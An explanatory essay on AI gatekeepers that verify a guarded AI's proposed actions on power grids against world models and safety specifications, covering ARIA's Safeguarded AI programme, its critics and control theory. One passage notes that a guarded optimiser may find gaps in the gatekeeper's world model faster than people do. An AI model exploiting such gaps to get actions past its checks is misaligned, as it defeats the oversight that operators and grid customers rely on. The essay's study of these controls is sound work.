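# How far an AI gatekeeper for infrastructure must model the systems around it

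## What an AI gatekeeper is and why its model might have to grow

An AI gatekeeper is a system that checks what another AI proposes to do and allows it only if the check shows that it meets a safety specification, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable and with what probability. The idea comes from a family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI. They aim for a mathematical proof of safety, or at least a proven upper bound on the chance of harm, because testing cannot cover every situation an AI will meet in use. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2024) gives balancing electricity grids as an example of work an AI might do under a gatekeeper.

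A power grid is a demanding test of the idea because it depends on so many outside systems. Pipelines bring gas to power stations, markets determine who generates and when, telecoms carry the control signals, weather affects both demand and wind farm output, and adjoining grids send or draw power across the border. These are neighbouring systems, meaning systems outside the gatekeeper's remit whose behaviour can change whether an action inside it is safe. If the gatekeeper has to model them, its model grows to include systems with neighbours of their own, which it may then have to model too. This repeated growth is called boundary creep. The worry is partly political, since a body that must understand the gas network and the power market to run a grid safely may end up with powers over both.

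### World model, specification and verifier

The gatekeeper checks the actions of an AI, called the guarded AI. On a power grid, the guarded AI might propose starting a gas-fired plant, discharging a battery or cutting an import. To judge the proposal, the gatekeeper needs a world model, an explicit mathematical description of the environment. Given the present state and an action, the world model returns what could happen next. It may return a set of probability distributions, because its writers may not know which one is right. A verifier then works out whether the action meets the safety specification in the world the model describes, and issues a certificate that an outsider can check.

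Let π be the guarded AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed), m the world model and φ the safety specification. The specification assigns each policy and model a number φ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that no customer loses supply within the next hour. The verifier computes or bounds that number. If the required value is 0.999999 and the verifier can prove only that the number is at least 0.9999, the gatekeeper blocks the proposal, even if nothing would have gone wrong.

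This approach is attractive largely because nobody has to understand how the guarded AI works internally. But it depends entirely on the model m. The proof is about m, so it remains mathematically valid even when the real grid does something that m rules out.

Designers can include some of this doubt in the calculation. Suppose the model's chance of being wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far, is at most ε. A policy that is certain to be safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and each step lasts half an hour, that minimum is about 95% over a day and 71% over a week, which no grid would accept. The limit ε must also hold in bad conditions. A model of gas supply that is nearly always right in an ordinary year may be wrong for days in a severe frost.

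### Sound overapproximation

The model does not have to be exact. For example, a traveller who needs to catch a train must first ride a bus, and the ride usually takes between 15 and 25 minutes. She knows nothing about the traffic lights, the roadworks or the driver, but she assumes that the ride could take anything up to 45 minutes and leaves home early enough to allow for that. Her assumption includes rides that never happen, such as one of two minutes, and she usually has to wait on the platform. But she will catch her train as long as no ride takes longer than 45 minutes.

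She is using a sound overapproximation, which is a model that includes everything that can happen and may also include things that never do. If a closed bridge can stretch the ride to 90 minutes, her model is unsound, and adding detail about traffic lights would not fix it. If she instead assumes that the bus might take six hours, the model is sound but nearly useless, because she would have to leave before dawn to catch a lunchtime train.

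A gatekeeper can treat people, companies and whole networks the same way. The world model gives a range of things that a consumer or a foreign grid might do, without probabilities, and the verifier must show that the action is safe under all of them. The model's level of detail can vary, with exact physics for the operator's own lines and a loose range for whatever lies beyond them. Critics doubt that anyone can build a model of a large system that is both sound and tight enough to be useful, especially where human behaviour matters. Supporters reply that grids are among the better candidates because engineers understand the physics well. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a survey of research directions, lists world models with formal guarantees as a line of work and describes them as still challenging to construct.

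### How a grid stays up

A system operator keeps a power grid balanced and within safe limits in real time. Swissgrid (2026), which runs Switzerland's transmission grid, says generation and consumption must match at all times to keep the frequency at 50 hertz, a task it calls simple to explain but hard to carry out.

Frequency is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second. The large generators on a connected grid spin in step. When consumers draw more power than the generators produce, the missing energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency drops. A surplus speeds them up. If the frequency falls too far, automatic devices cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. Power stations may also disconnect to protect their equipment, which deepens the shortage.

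Most of the matching happens in advance. Producers and suppliers trade electricity for blocks of time, commonly a quarter or half an hour, and send the operator schedules of what they intend to generate or use. The operator deals with any difference between the schedules and what actually happens. Swissgrid lists inaccurate forecasts of weather or consumption, sudden changes at power plants and exceptional flows on the international grid among the causes of such differences. The operator has to compensate for the weather and the international flows even though they originate outside the Swiss grid.

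Grid operators hold reserve, meaning generation or flexible demand that is ready to meet a sudden imbalance. Reserve is expensive, and how much an operator holds depends partly on how much it knows. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* puts the cost of balancing in Britain at over £3 billion a year, and argues that operators keep extra fossil-fuel plants ready because they don't know in detail how close they are to a blackout.

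A balanced grid can still be unsafe, because each line can carry only so much power. Suppose two parallel lines, each with a limit of 1,000 megawatts, carry 600 megawatts apiece into a region. Then a fault takes one out, and within moments nearly all of the 1,200 megawatts flows down the other. That line overheats, its protection equipment disconnects it, and the power moves to lines further away, which may overload in turn. Engineers call this a cascading failure, and it is how a local fault becomes a regional blackout.

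The standard defence is the N−1 rule, which requires a grid with N components to stay within its limits after losing any one of them. Under this rule the two lines may carry no more than 1,000 megawatts between them. A grid gatekeeper's safety specification would almost certainly include N−1, as a requirement that if any one component on a list is lost, the flow on every surviving line stays below that line's limit.

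Who writes the list matters. Three gas-fired power stations appear as separate entries on a map of the electricity network, but a map of the gas network may show that one pipeline feeds all three. A verifier working from the electrical map alone could correctly prove that the grid survives the loss of any one station, even though the grid would collapse if the pipeline failed.

### Boundary creep in five steps

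The pipeline example is one instance of a general argument, which runs as follows.

1. A proof about an action's real effects must cover whatever can materially change those effects.
2. Neighbouring systems can materially change them.
3. So the gatekeeper must model its neighbouring systems.
4. Those systems have neighbours too, and the same reasoning applies to them.
5. A larger model brings larger authority.

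The opening premise is hard to deny, but a designer can avoid it by choosing a weaker specification. For example, the specification might require only that the guarded AI never instruct a generator to exceed its rated output. The verifier can confirm that from the instruction itself, without a world model. But a grid can black out while every generator stays within its rating, so meeting this specification would not guarantee that the gatekeeper prevents a blackout. Whether, and how much, neighbouring systems can change the outcome (step 2) is an empirical question, better settled by the history of blackouts than by theory.

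The argument becomes doubtful at step 3, because a gatekeeper can put a bound on a neighbour instead of modelling it, as the bus passenger does. Two systems affect each other through an interface, which is the set of quantities that pass between them, such as power flow, price, fuel pressure and data. An interface assumption is a stated limit on what the neighbour may do at the interface, used in place of a model of its interior. For example, a gatekeeper might assume that imports over a certain cable lie between zero and 1,000 megawatts and can drop to zero without warning. It then needs 1,000 megawatts of reserve, but no knowledge of the foreign grid at the far end.

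Reserves are harder to set when there are many neighbours. If the gatekeeper assumes that all of them may hit their worst case at the same time, the reserves it needs become enormously expensive. If it assumes that only one will fail at a time, a common cause can defeat it. This is a single event that strikes several systems at once, as extreme cold can freeze gas wells, raise demand and cut imports in the same week. To choose a level between these extremes, the operator has to know how the neighbours' failures are correlated, and it is not clear how much of that anyone can learn without looking inside them.

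Step 4 fails if influence fades with distance. If the neighbouring systems form rings around the grid, and each passes on at most a fraction r of any disturbance to the next ring inward, a disturbance that starts k rings out arrives with at most rᵏ of its original size. If r is 0.3, a disturbance from the fourth ring arrives at less than 1% of its original size, and the gatekeeper can stop modelling there and add a small margin. But the number of neighbours also matters. If each system has b neighbours further out and their effects add up, the total from ring k can reach (b·r)ᵏ times the size of a single disturbance. With three neighbours each and the same r, the fourth ring can contribute about 66% of that size.

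Real systems depart from this picture in both directions. Many disturbances die out quickly because reserve and protection equipment exist to absorb them. A cascade grows as it travels, so r is greater than one. A change in frequency hardly fades at all. When a large power station fails at one end of a connected grid, the frequency drops at the other end within seconds. A common cause, such as a cold front, reaches the grid, the gas network and the telephone masts directly instead of travelling through the rings.

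A more detailed model does not necessarily bring more authority, contrary to step 5. System operators depend on elaborate models of the atmosphere and have no power over it. They could likewise model a gas network in detail and have no say in how its owner runs it. But knowledge can still lead to power through the interface assumptions that were supposed to make modelling unnecessary. An assumption about a neighbour is useful only while the neighbour keeps to it, so an operator who relies on a limit has a reason to want it written into a contract or a regulation, and later perhaps to want the right to enforce it. A gatekeeper could therefore keep its model small and still gain authority.

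### Four levels of authority

"Authority" covers a wide range of powers, and treating them all alike makes it easy to overstate the argument. The table divides them into four levels, using the example of a system operator that depends on a gas pipeline company.

| Level of authority | What the operator may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Receive data | Use what the neighbour chooses to share | The pipeline company publishes its pressures each hour |
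| Compel data | Require the neighbour to report | The company must give notice of any fault that affects a power station |
| Recommend action | Advise the neighbour, which may decline | The operator asks the company to postpone maintenance until after a cold spell |
| Order action | Instruct the neighbour, which must comply | The operator directs the company to supply power stations first |

Compelling a neighbour to hand over data takes more authority than receiving it, but far less than running the neighbour's business. At every level, the powers belong to a legal entity, such as a system operator or a regulator, which would have to decide separately whether to let software exercise them.

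The gatekeeper's original power is a veto that applies only to the guarded AI's proposals, and it is not one of the four. A gatekeeper with no other power could refuse to let the guarded AI rely on a gas-fired plant, but it could not make the pipeline company raise the pressure.

Even so, a veto matters more on a grid than in most settings. Software that designs clinical trials can wait while people argue over a rejected proposal, but a grid constantly needs new instructions, and blocking one may itself cause an imbalance. A gatekeeper therefore needs a trusted backup controller to take over when it blocks the guarded AI. A veto can also put pressure on outsiders over whom the gatekeeper has no legal power. If the gatekeeper rejected every import from grids that withheld their data, those grids would lose sales until they shared it.

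### Evidence from human operators

The best test of the argument would be a gatekeeper in charge of a real grid, with a record of what its designers had to add to its model over the years. No such gatekeeper has come to light, although a utility could be running one without saying so publicly. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, a project to develop safeguarded AI for small devices at the edge of the grid, system operators have not adopted AI methods for coordinating these devices because the methods lack safety guarantees. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of the ARIA programme that funds the project, still names grid balancing as a hoped-for use but puts cybersecurity first. In research closer to grid operation, Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, used a simulated local grid to test gates that check an AI agent's requests against a model of the network.

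AI is entering control rooms, mostly as an adviser or an optimiser. NESO, Britain's system operator, is developing a "Grand Optimiser" with Tapestry, a venture of Google's parent company Alphabet, to improve the instructions its control room sends to power stations, wind farms and batteries. Steiner, writing for the Swiss operator Swissgrid, describes an optimiser for the energy it uses to correct imbalances, and presents the optimiser as a basis for further automation. VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026) reports on GridCompanion, a German assistant that helps with analysis in a laboratory control room without interfering in grid operations. Looking at utilities more broadly, Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that they use AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, but that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use.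 None of these accounts describes using a formal proof to decide whether an action goes ahead.

The evidence therefore has to come from human system operators, who have faced the same problem of scope for decades. They too work from a model of the grid, test their plans against the loss of components, and have to decide how much of the gas network or a neighbouring country's system to include. They also deal with the same physics as a gatekeeper would. Rulebooks and official inquiries can show what happened at the doubtful steps of the argument: whether leaving a neighbouring system out of the model has led to failures, whether the remedy was a bigger model or a better bound, and whether operators gained new powers with it.

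A gatekeeper differs from human operators in ways that could affect how large its model becomes. Human operators rely on margins and judgement, not proofs of safety, so they can work with a model they know is incomplete. A single omitted behaviour can invalidate a formal proof, so there would be more pressure to expand a gatekeeper's model. AI may also make large models far less work to write, which would remove one of the limits on human operators' models. But proofs about large models may take so much computation that designers keep the models small.

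A gatekeeper also has to deal with the AI it guards, and human operators face nothing quite like that. A capable optimiser searches for whatever the rules allow, and may find gaps in a world model much faster than traders or power companies find gaps in a market's rules.

The record is also biased. Blackouts lead to inquiries, which tend to recommend more data, wider models and stronger powers. No one writes a report about a neighbouring system that an operator ignored for forty years without harm, so a collection of famous failures will make boundary creep look more common than it is. The order of events doesn't establish the cause either. When an operator gains both a wider model and a new power after a blackout, the model may have created the need for the power, or a legislature may have granted both in response to public anger.

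## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme and the scope of its models

Safeguarded AI is ARIA's programme to develop gatekeepers and the mathematics behind them. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. David Dalrymple, its first director, published a programme thesis in February 2024 and revised it after public comment. ARIA then invited research proposals in a series of calls. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, published a new thesis in May 2026. Anyone who builds a gatekeeper has to decide how much of the world to model, and these documents contain several answers that are hard to reconcile.

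### "Task-relevant aspects"

In his revised thesis, Dalrymple wants AI tools to help experts build a mathematical model of the "task-relevant aspects of the real world". This excludes many details, such as the colour of the pylons in a model for balancing a grid, which does need the capacity of each line. But where the model ends is still unclear, because anything that can change the outcome of a task is relevant to it. A pipeline that feeds three power stations is relevant to choosing which stations to run, even though the grid operator doesn't control it.

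Other passages in the thesis are broader. Dalrymple wants models of "all the causal pathways by which task-specific AI deployments may cause harm". Such a model may have to extend beyond the AI's narrow task, since the resulting harm can spread through several industries.

He also wants models from different fields to work together. His two examples are that a lockdown changes the pattern of demand on a power grid and that vaccine research changes the course of an epidemic. Together, these effects link vaccine research to demand on the grid.

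A grid gatekeeper could avoid modelling that whole chain by assuming a range for demand. If the operator expects 30,000 megawatts at midday, the range might have to go down to 22,000 to allow for a sudden lockdown. The operator would then have to be ready for a surplus of 8,000 megawatts every day, even in years without an epidemic. That burden is a reason to add an epidemic model, which would allow a narrower range in those years. A rule that applies the wide range only after a government announces a lockdown would also allow this, without any epidemiology.

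Two other requirements in the thesis limit the models' growth. Teams of people must audit the models, because every proof depends on them, and people can read only so much. Dalrymple also looks for applications where the science is settled and small errors in the starting data don't overwhelm the prediction. The physics of a grid meets both conditions. Weather, which affects demand and wind output, fails the second beyond a week or two, although he lists weather prediction among the areas of interest.

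Even a model with a fixed boundary needs updating. Dalrymple's list of energy applications includes keeping network models up to date as households install solar panels. A street modelled before the panels were installed may now send power back to the grid on sunny afternoons instead of only drawing it.

### Harm from within the system

The thesis is narrower on specifications. In the section on training AI controllers, Dalrymple says that during the programme specifications should focus particularly on "harm that might be caused from within the system itself". On a strict reading, a gatekeeper would be responsible for a controller that overloads a line but not for a burst pipeline.

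His example of a specification shows why the separation is difficult. It limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Let Hₐ be 1 if a customer loses supply after the AI takes action a, and 0 otherwise, and let H₀ be the same quantity if the AI does nothing. The specification then requires

P(Hₐ = 1 and H₀ = 0) ≤ δ,

where δ is the highest acceptable probability.

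Suppose the AI proposes to move 500 megawatts of generation from a hydroelectric plant to a gas-fired station. The station's gas pipeline has a one in a thousand chance of failing in the next hour, and if it fails, customers who would have kept their power under the old arrangement will lose it. The proposal therefore adds 0.001 to the probability on the left. If the gas-fired station had already been supplying that power and the AI had changed nothing, the same failure would add nothing, because the customers would have lost power anyway.

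The specification therefore excludes harm the AI had no part in, but the model must still include the pipeline, because the verifier can't assess the switch to gas without an estimate of how likely the pipeline is to fail. "Doing nothing" is also an awkward baseline for a grid, where leaving every instruction unchanged while demand rises would cause a shortage. A more sensible baseline would be whatever the existing operator would have done.

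Dalrymple asks for guarantees that cover a finite period. Shortening that period also limits the model, because fewer neighbouring systems have time to affect the result. Pipelines store gas, so a fault far upstream may take hours to reach a power station. A proof about the next five minutes can therefore treat the current gas pressure as given. The model must still include telecoms faults, which can matter within a second.

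But a series of safe five-minute steps can lead to a dangerous state. An AI might run gas-fired stations hard all afternoon, with every step passing the check, and reach the evening peak with too little gas left. Dalrymple wants the backup controller's guarantee to hold in a wider range of situations than the main controller's. If that backup relies on gas, the gatekeeper has to check that enough gas will remain for it, so its model must include the slow-changing gas supply that the short horizon had excluded.

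### A model of everything critical

In April 2024, ARIA invited mathematicians to develop a language for world models. The language would describe the aspects of reality relevant to a task. The call's most ambitious goal for it is a "coherent composite of models" of all the processes critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. Each AI in a global safeguarding network would use the composite to ensure that no other AI, inside or outside the network, took an action whose risk of catastrophe exceeded a limit set by society. The network would also work to reduce other dangers, such as pandemics and climate change.

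If anyone built this network, boundary creep would have reached its limit by design, and the system's authority would have grown along with its model. A gatekeeper with a veto over one guarded AI can prevent that AI from making a pandemic worse, but it can't organise testing or close an airport. A network that actively fights pandemics would at least have to recommend such actions to governments and companies, and might have to order them.

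This was an aspiration in a call for mathematical research, for which ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards worth up to £3.5 million in the first year. It was limited to catastrophes, so it might cover a blackout that lasted for weeks across a continent but would not cover a two-hour blackout in one city.

ARIA's technical requirements in the call included separate models that could run side by side and agree at specified interfaces. A gas model and an electricity model, for example, might have to agree on how much fuel each power station receives. ARIA also wanted a change to one component to require only a small change to the proof about the whole. Adding a neighbouring system to a model would then take far less work than starting again, so developers would have more reason to build a larger one.

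The same language could also help a designer keep a model small. ARIA wanted it to support proofs that a simple model is a sound overapproximation of a detailed one. For example, the gas company could maintain a full model of its network, and the electricity gatekeeper could use a single limit on fuel pressure and a proof that the pressure in the full model always stays within that limit.

Some of the conflict between the narrow and broad statements disappears if the composite is a library of models from which each gatekeeper takes only what it needs. The library could then cover far more than any one gatekeeper uses. But someone still has to decide which models a grid gatekeeper needs, so the question of how far it must model the systems around it remains.

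### Containing the growth or planning it

Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, discussed this question with Ammann and Ben Goldhaber in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview about a paper they had written with Dalrymple and others. Goldhaber worked at FAR AI, an organisation that incubates AI safety research. Labenz accepted that a self-driving car needn't predict what a pedestrian will contribute to society, but he found it much harder to say where the model should stop for a more general system.

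Ammann proposed limiting each model to a domain, such as a nuclear plant or a power grid. She acknowledged that these systems interact with the rest of the world, and said the model should include what designers know about those interactions and treat the rest as uncertainty at its boundary. This approach in effect relies on assumptions about how each system and its surroundings affect each other.

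Ammann also acknowledged the drawback of this caution, using the example of software that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences. If the software relied on a model so crude that everything was uncertain, it would block every order, which would be safe but useless. She wanted researchers to keep improving their understanding while staying conservative where they lacked it. Her boundary for what to model can therefore move. If uncertainty about the gas network makes a grid gatekeeper reject too many good actions, researchers would need to learn more about the gas network.

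Goldhaber agreed with her but wanted to go further. He proposed an "oil spot strategy" that would start with physical infrastructure and software, where models are easier to build, and gradually spread to other areas. The phrase comes from counter-insurgency, where an army secures a few places and extends its control outward. Goldhaber expected the models to fit together, so that each new one would add protection against hostile people and hostile AI. He also expected better AI to make modelling easier, but was unsure whether the approach would ever work for messier matters such as human relationships.

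The two positions can both be right, because Ammann was describing the model behind one gatekeeper, while Goldhaber was describing how many domains might eventually have gatekeepers. A hundred small models could together cover much of the economy.

Setting a model's scope is harder where two separately modelled systems meet. If the gas network had its own verified model, the electricity gatekeeper could use it to replace a loose assumption about fuel with a tighter one and run the grid more cheaply, but it would then have to deal with the details of the gas network. Alternatively, the gas company might use its model to guarantee a minimum pressure, and the electricity gatekeeper would need only that number. The choice depends on whether the guarantee is tight enough to be useful and on who pays if the company breaks it.

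### Moving the difficulty into the model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with around a million users, likes formal verification but criticises this approach. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that a world model, a specification and a verifier have only "moved it around a bit", where "it" is the safety problem, because somebody must now show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spent the time listing what could go wrong and asking directly whether each possibility would be a problem.

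Andrew Dickson, another critic, makes a similar point about Mars landers. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover in 2021, but the proof covered the program, not the landing. According to a failure analysis he cites, software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk in missions to Mars, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk in place. The comparison somewhat overstates the problem for grids, since a lander gets one attempt in a place nobody has visited, while grid operators have decades of measurements from the same equipment. But those measurements contain few examples of the combinations of failures that cause the worst blackouts.

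Dickson adds that even a correct model needs accurate data about the starting state, which can be harder to get than the model itself. For a grid, neighbours hold some of that data, such as the pressure in a gas pipe, the fuel left in a tank or the charge in the batteries at a telephone mast. An operator that cannot persuade a neighbour to share data has a reason to ask for the power to compel it, which falls within the lower levels of authority.

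Ammann's 2026 thesis includes research on proofs that outsiders can check without seeing the sensitive information behind them. A pipeline company might prove that its pressure will stay above a limit without revealing its customers or contracts. It would still need a reason to produce the proof, and a regulator might have to give it one.

Ammann has answered the general objection by arguing that a model must be sound but need not be complete. She would add a monitor that compares the model with incoming measurements and hands control to a more cautious system when the two diverge. She limits her claim to domains that scientists understand well and where individual choices average out, and she counts electricity grids among them.

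Averaging works well for households. If a million households each vary independently by about 1 kilowatt around an average of half a kilowatt, their total demand is 500 megawatts and typically varies by only 1 megawatt, because the variation in the total grows with the square root of the number of households. Demand is no longer independent on a cold evening, when everyone turns up the heating, but an operator can model the effect of temperature. Averaging doesn't work for a neighbouring system made up of one pipeline company or a few large traders. The grid's customers therefore fit Ammann's condition better than many of the systems around the grid.

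Hatfield-Dodds dismissed the idea that anyone could build a sound overapproximation of such systems that was tight enough to be useful. He thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who really believed they had a guarantee. He also complained that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when asked whether the method is feasible, but about the dangers of advanced AI in general when asked why it matters. A working demonstration would change his mind, and he said he would love to see one.

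His point about monitoring is the weakest of these. A monitor supports the guarantee by checking whether its assumptions still hold. On a grid, however, the warning may come too late, because a cascading failure can spread faster than control can pass to a backup. His demand for a demonstration is harder to answer, because Ammann cannot point to a grid gatekeeper that blocks few good actions and never approves a bad one. Such a gatekeeper would support her case more than any argument about soundness.

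The programme has since come closer to Hatfield-Dodds's view of where the difficulty lies. In the new thesis, Ammann writes that as AI does more of the proving, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. She treats this as a task for the programme and wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions, while Hatfield-Dodds sees the same difficulty as a reason to doubt the approach.

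### A small piece of the grid

The programme's grid project, Oxford's SAGEflex, concerns the coordination of small devices at the edge of the grid, such as home batteries, car chargers and heat pumps. A hypothetical example shows how far a model for this job could stay local, and where it would have to include systems beyond the local grid.

Suppose 100 homes on a street share a transformer with a limit of 500 kilowatts. Each home has a 7-kilowatt car charger, and everything else uses at most 220 kilowatts. A gatekeeper can allow up to 40 cars to charge at once, because 40 chargers draw 280 kilowatts and bring the maximum total to 500. To prove that the transformer is safe, the gatekeeper needs the transformer's limit, the rating of the chargers and a bound on the other demand. It can ignore gas pipelines, power markets and foreign grids.

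Suppose that 10,000 such streets use the same software, and that it starts charging the permitted number of cars as soon as the electricity price falls at midnight. Every street stays within its limit, but 400,000 chargers switch on together and add 2,800 megawatts of demand, as much as two or three large nuclear reactors produce. The frequency drops across the whole grid, even though the proof for each street was correct, because each proof covered only its own street.

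The local gatekeepers could prevent this without a model of the national grid, by accepting a limit on how fast each street's demand may rise or by waiting a random interval before charging each car. But somebody with a view of the whole grid has to choose the limit, and the gatekeepers have to follow it. The local models remain small because a body above the gatekeepers has some authority over what they do.

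### Cybersecurity first

The programme changed course in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He had planned to fund a dedicated team to train AI to build and check models, but now expected many of those abilities to arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved its £18 million budget to the modelling and proof tools.

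Dalrymple also broadened the tools' scope beyond AI that controls physical systems to include software, hardware, groups of AI agents and less formal kinds of knowledge. His leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. He noted that power grids and water systems once sent their control signals over dedicated wires, but many of those connections now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them.

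A firewall that helps protect a grid needs a much smaller model than a gatekeeper for grid operations. When an instruction to disconnect a line arrives, the firewall checks whether it comes from a permitted sender in a permitted form. It doesn't need to predict what will happen to the other lines, but this means it will also pass a disastrous instruction from an authorised control room.

Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser and Ammann its director. Her thesis of May 2026 confirmed the new direction and gave a second, political reason for it. In 2024, Dalrymple had hoped for a worldwide scientific consensus that the most capable AI could be used only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. He argued that rival powers would have reason to cooperate if this approach could make advanced AI safe to use within 15 years and, in the meantime, deliver more than 5% of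 the value of unconstrained AI. Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so she turned to making society more resilient.

This leaves the global network of safeguarding AIs without the agreement it would probably have needed. The programme's change of course is weak evidence for or against boundary creep, because neither reason for it was that the models had grown too large or that their boundaries had failed.

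The boundary is easier to draw in cybersecurity. In its £20 million call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA describes the attack surface of "pure cyber" as "bounded and, in principle, fully characterisable". ARIA uses the term for attacks that only send data to running code. If a proof shows that the code never departs from its specification, such an attack has no unintended behaviour to exploit.

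ARIA draws this boundary by excluding attacks that trick employees, badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers and physical leaks such as a chip's power use, which it says other defences must deal with. It estimates that the remaining, purely cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of the cost lies outside the boundary. A grid gatekeeper's job could be defined just as narrowly, but the grid's operator would still be accountable for blackouts caused by something the gatekeeper didn't cover.

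Even within these limits, the model also tends to grow downward, to include the compiler and the chip. A compiler can turn correct source code into a faulty program, and a correct program can run on a faulty chip. ARIA wants to extend proofs through these layers because attackers can work in any layer below the verified one. This growth resembles boundary creep, but it stops at the chip design because there are no more layers of code below it. The proofs also take a lot of work. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. ARIA is counting on AI to reduce that work.

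ARIA acknowledges in its call that a specification may be incomplete, that designers may overlook a route of attack, and that assumptions may fail in use, so it doesn't rely on proofs alone. Each team will spend six weeks building and verifying a component, and a separate team will then attack it for a week. The builders then have a week to study the results and choose the next target. This process can reveal an omission in the model within two months, without waiting for a real attack. Grid operators have no equally safe way to test their models, because they can't cut off a region's gas in January to observe the effects.

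Ammann still lists energy dispatch, forecasting and transmission planning as possible applications. She warns that proving directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible, and suggests training a second AI to find a certificate that is easier to check. One kind of certificate assigns a number to every state of the grid, like the height of a ball in a bowl, and shows that the controller always lowers the number. When she published the thesis, ARIA still had money to allocate to applications, and she had not decided whether to open another call for them in 2027, the programme's last year.

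## When a neighbour can be bounded instead of modelled

Boundary creep depends on the claim that a gatekeeper must model the systems around it, because a stated limit on their behaviour would not be enough. Two results from the 1970s appear to support this claim, but both prove less than their summaries suggest. People often summarise the good regulator theorem as showing that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system, and the internal model principle as showing that a controller that cancels a disturbance perfectly must contain a model of the disturbance.

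### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) studies a regulator that responds to events in another system, where the event and the response together determine the outcome. On a power grid, the event might be the failure of a power station, the response an order to start another one, and the outcome the resulting frequency. The paper measures success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero when the same outcome always occurs and rises as the outcomes become more varied. The best regulator keeps this entropy as low as possible.

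Conant and Ashby prove this by supposing that a regulator sometimes answers the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Using one answer more often and the other less would make the outcomes less varied and so lower their entropy. All of an optimal regulator's answers to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them without losing anything. It then has a fixed rule that assigns one answer to each event, and Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a rule a model of the system.

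This is a weak sense of "model". A printed table that lists a response for each event would qualify, and so would a rule that gives the same response to every event, if that works best. The rule has to distinguish events only when they need different responses, and it doesn't have to reproduce their causes. For example, an operator who replaces 500 lost megawatts with 500 from elsewhere can follow the same rule whether a pipeline burst or a turbine broke.

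Conant and Ashby's theorem also covers only the simplest optimal regulators. They acknowledge that others may do equally well without being models, though they call those regulators unnecessarily complex. Low entropy is also different from safety, since a permanently blacked-out grid has zero entropy.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the 1970 paper doesn't establish the claim in its title, as blog posts by Baez and Wentworth had already noted. They add that artificial life researchers have built many simple simulated creatures and robots that do their tasks with no apparent model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) also describes the theorem's premises as highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

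Virgo and colleagues proved a replacement that applies more widely. They start from a set of acceptable joint states of the regulator and its environment. The regulator succeeds if those states include a group that the pair never leaves once inside it. An observer can then interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. But this model of the environment may be trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which holds a door open without sensing anything or changing. An observer could credit it with a single permanent belief, that the world is in a state in which the doorstop works.

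Reserve can limit the effect of a failure in a neighbouring grid. An operator that always keeps 1,000 megawatts of working reserve for a cable of that capacity can replace any power lost from the cable, whatever happens to the foreign grid.

The beliefs in this theorem are lists of possible states, without probabilities. Virgo and colleagues allow the regulator to forget, so after an observation its list may still include states that the evidence has ruled out, but it may never omit a state that is still possible. A sound overapproximation must meet the same requirement. The regulator can therefore discard detail about a neighbour as long as every state on its list is acceptable.

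Although a doorstop works whether or not anyone understands why, a gatekeeper has to prove in advance that an action is safe, so somebody must write down the limit on the neighbour and have a good reason to believe it.

### The internal model principle

Francis and Wonham proved the internal model principle in 1976 for linear systems, in which doubling a cause doubles its effect. They showed that a controller can completely remove the lasting effect of a disturbance, and keep doing so when some of the system's properties change slightly, only if it measures the quantity it controls and its feedback loop contains a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance.

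Suppose a power station fails and leaves a constant shortage of 500 megawatts. A simple controller adds 2,500 megawatts for every hertz by which the frequency falls below 50. If nothing else responds, the controller covers the shortage only once the frequency has dropped by 0.2 hertz. The frequency then stays at 49.8 hertz, because the controller would withdraw the extra power if the frequency recovered.

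A better controller keeps adding power while the frequency is below 50 Hz, then holds its output steady. It can do this because it has an internal model of the shortage, a memory that, like the shortage, stays constant when nothing acts on it. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls once a day, the controller would need a component that oscillates with the same period.

This memory copies how the disturbance changes over time at the point where it enters the grid. It contains no information about the power station, its fuel or its owner, so it would also work if a trader's mistake had caused the shortage.

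The principle is also about perfect regulation. Wonham (2018) states it as two assertions for a very general class of systems. If a controller measures its error and regulates perfectly, it has an internal model. If its regulation stays perfect when the system changes slightly, it must both measure its error and have an internal model. Grid operators don't aim for perfect regulation, because they can let the frequency vary within a narrow band.

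That tolerance matters for later versions of the theorem too. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) examines a more general version by Hepburn and Wonham, which assumes that once the system reaches its target, the controller can run without reacting to what it measures. Baltieri and colleagues note that this assumption fails when a controller faces noise and has a margin of error, because it must keep reacting to stay within the margin. Frequency control is such a case. Hepburn and Wonham's version also assumes that each state of the environment eventually goes with only one state of the whole system, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to justify in practice.

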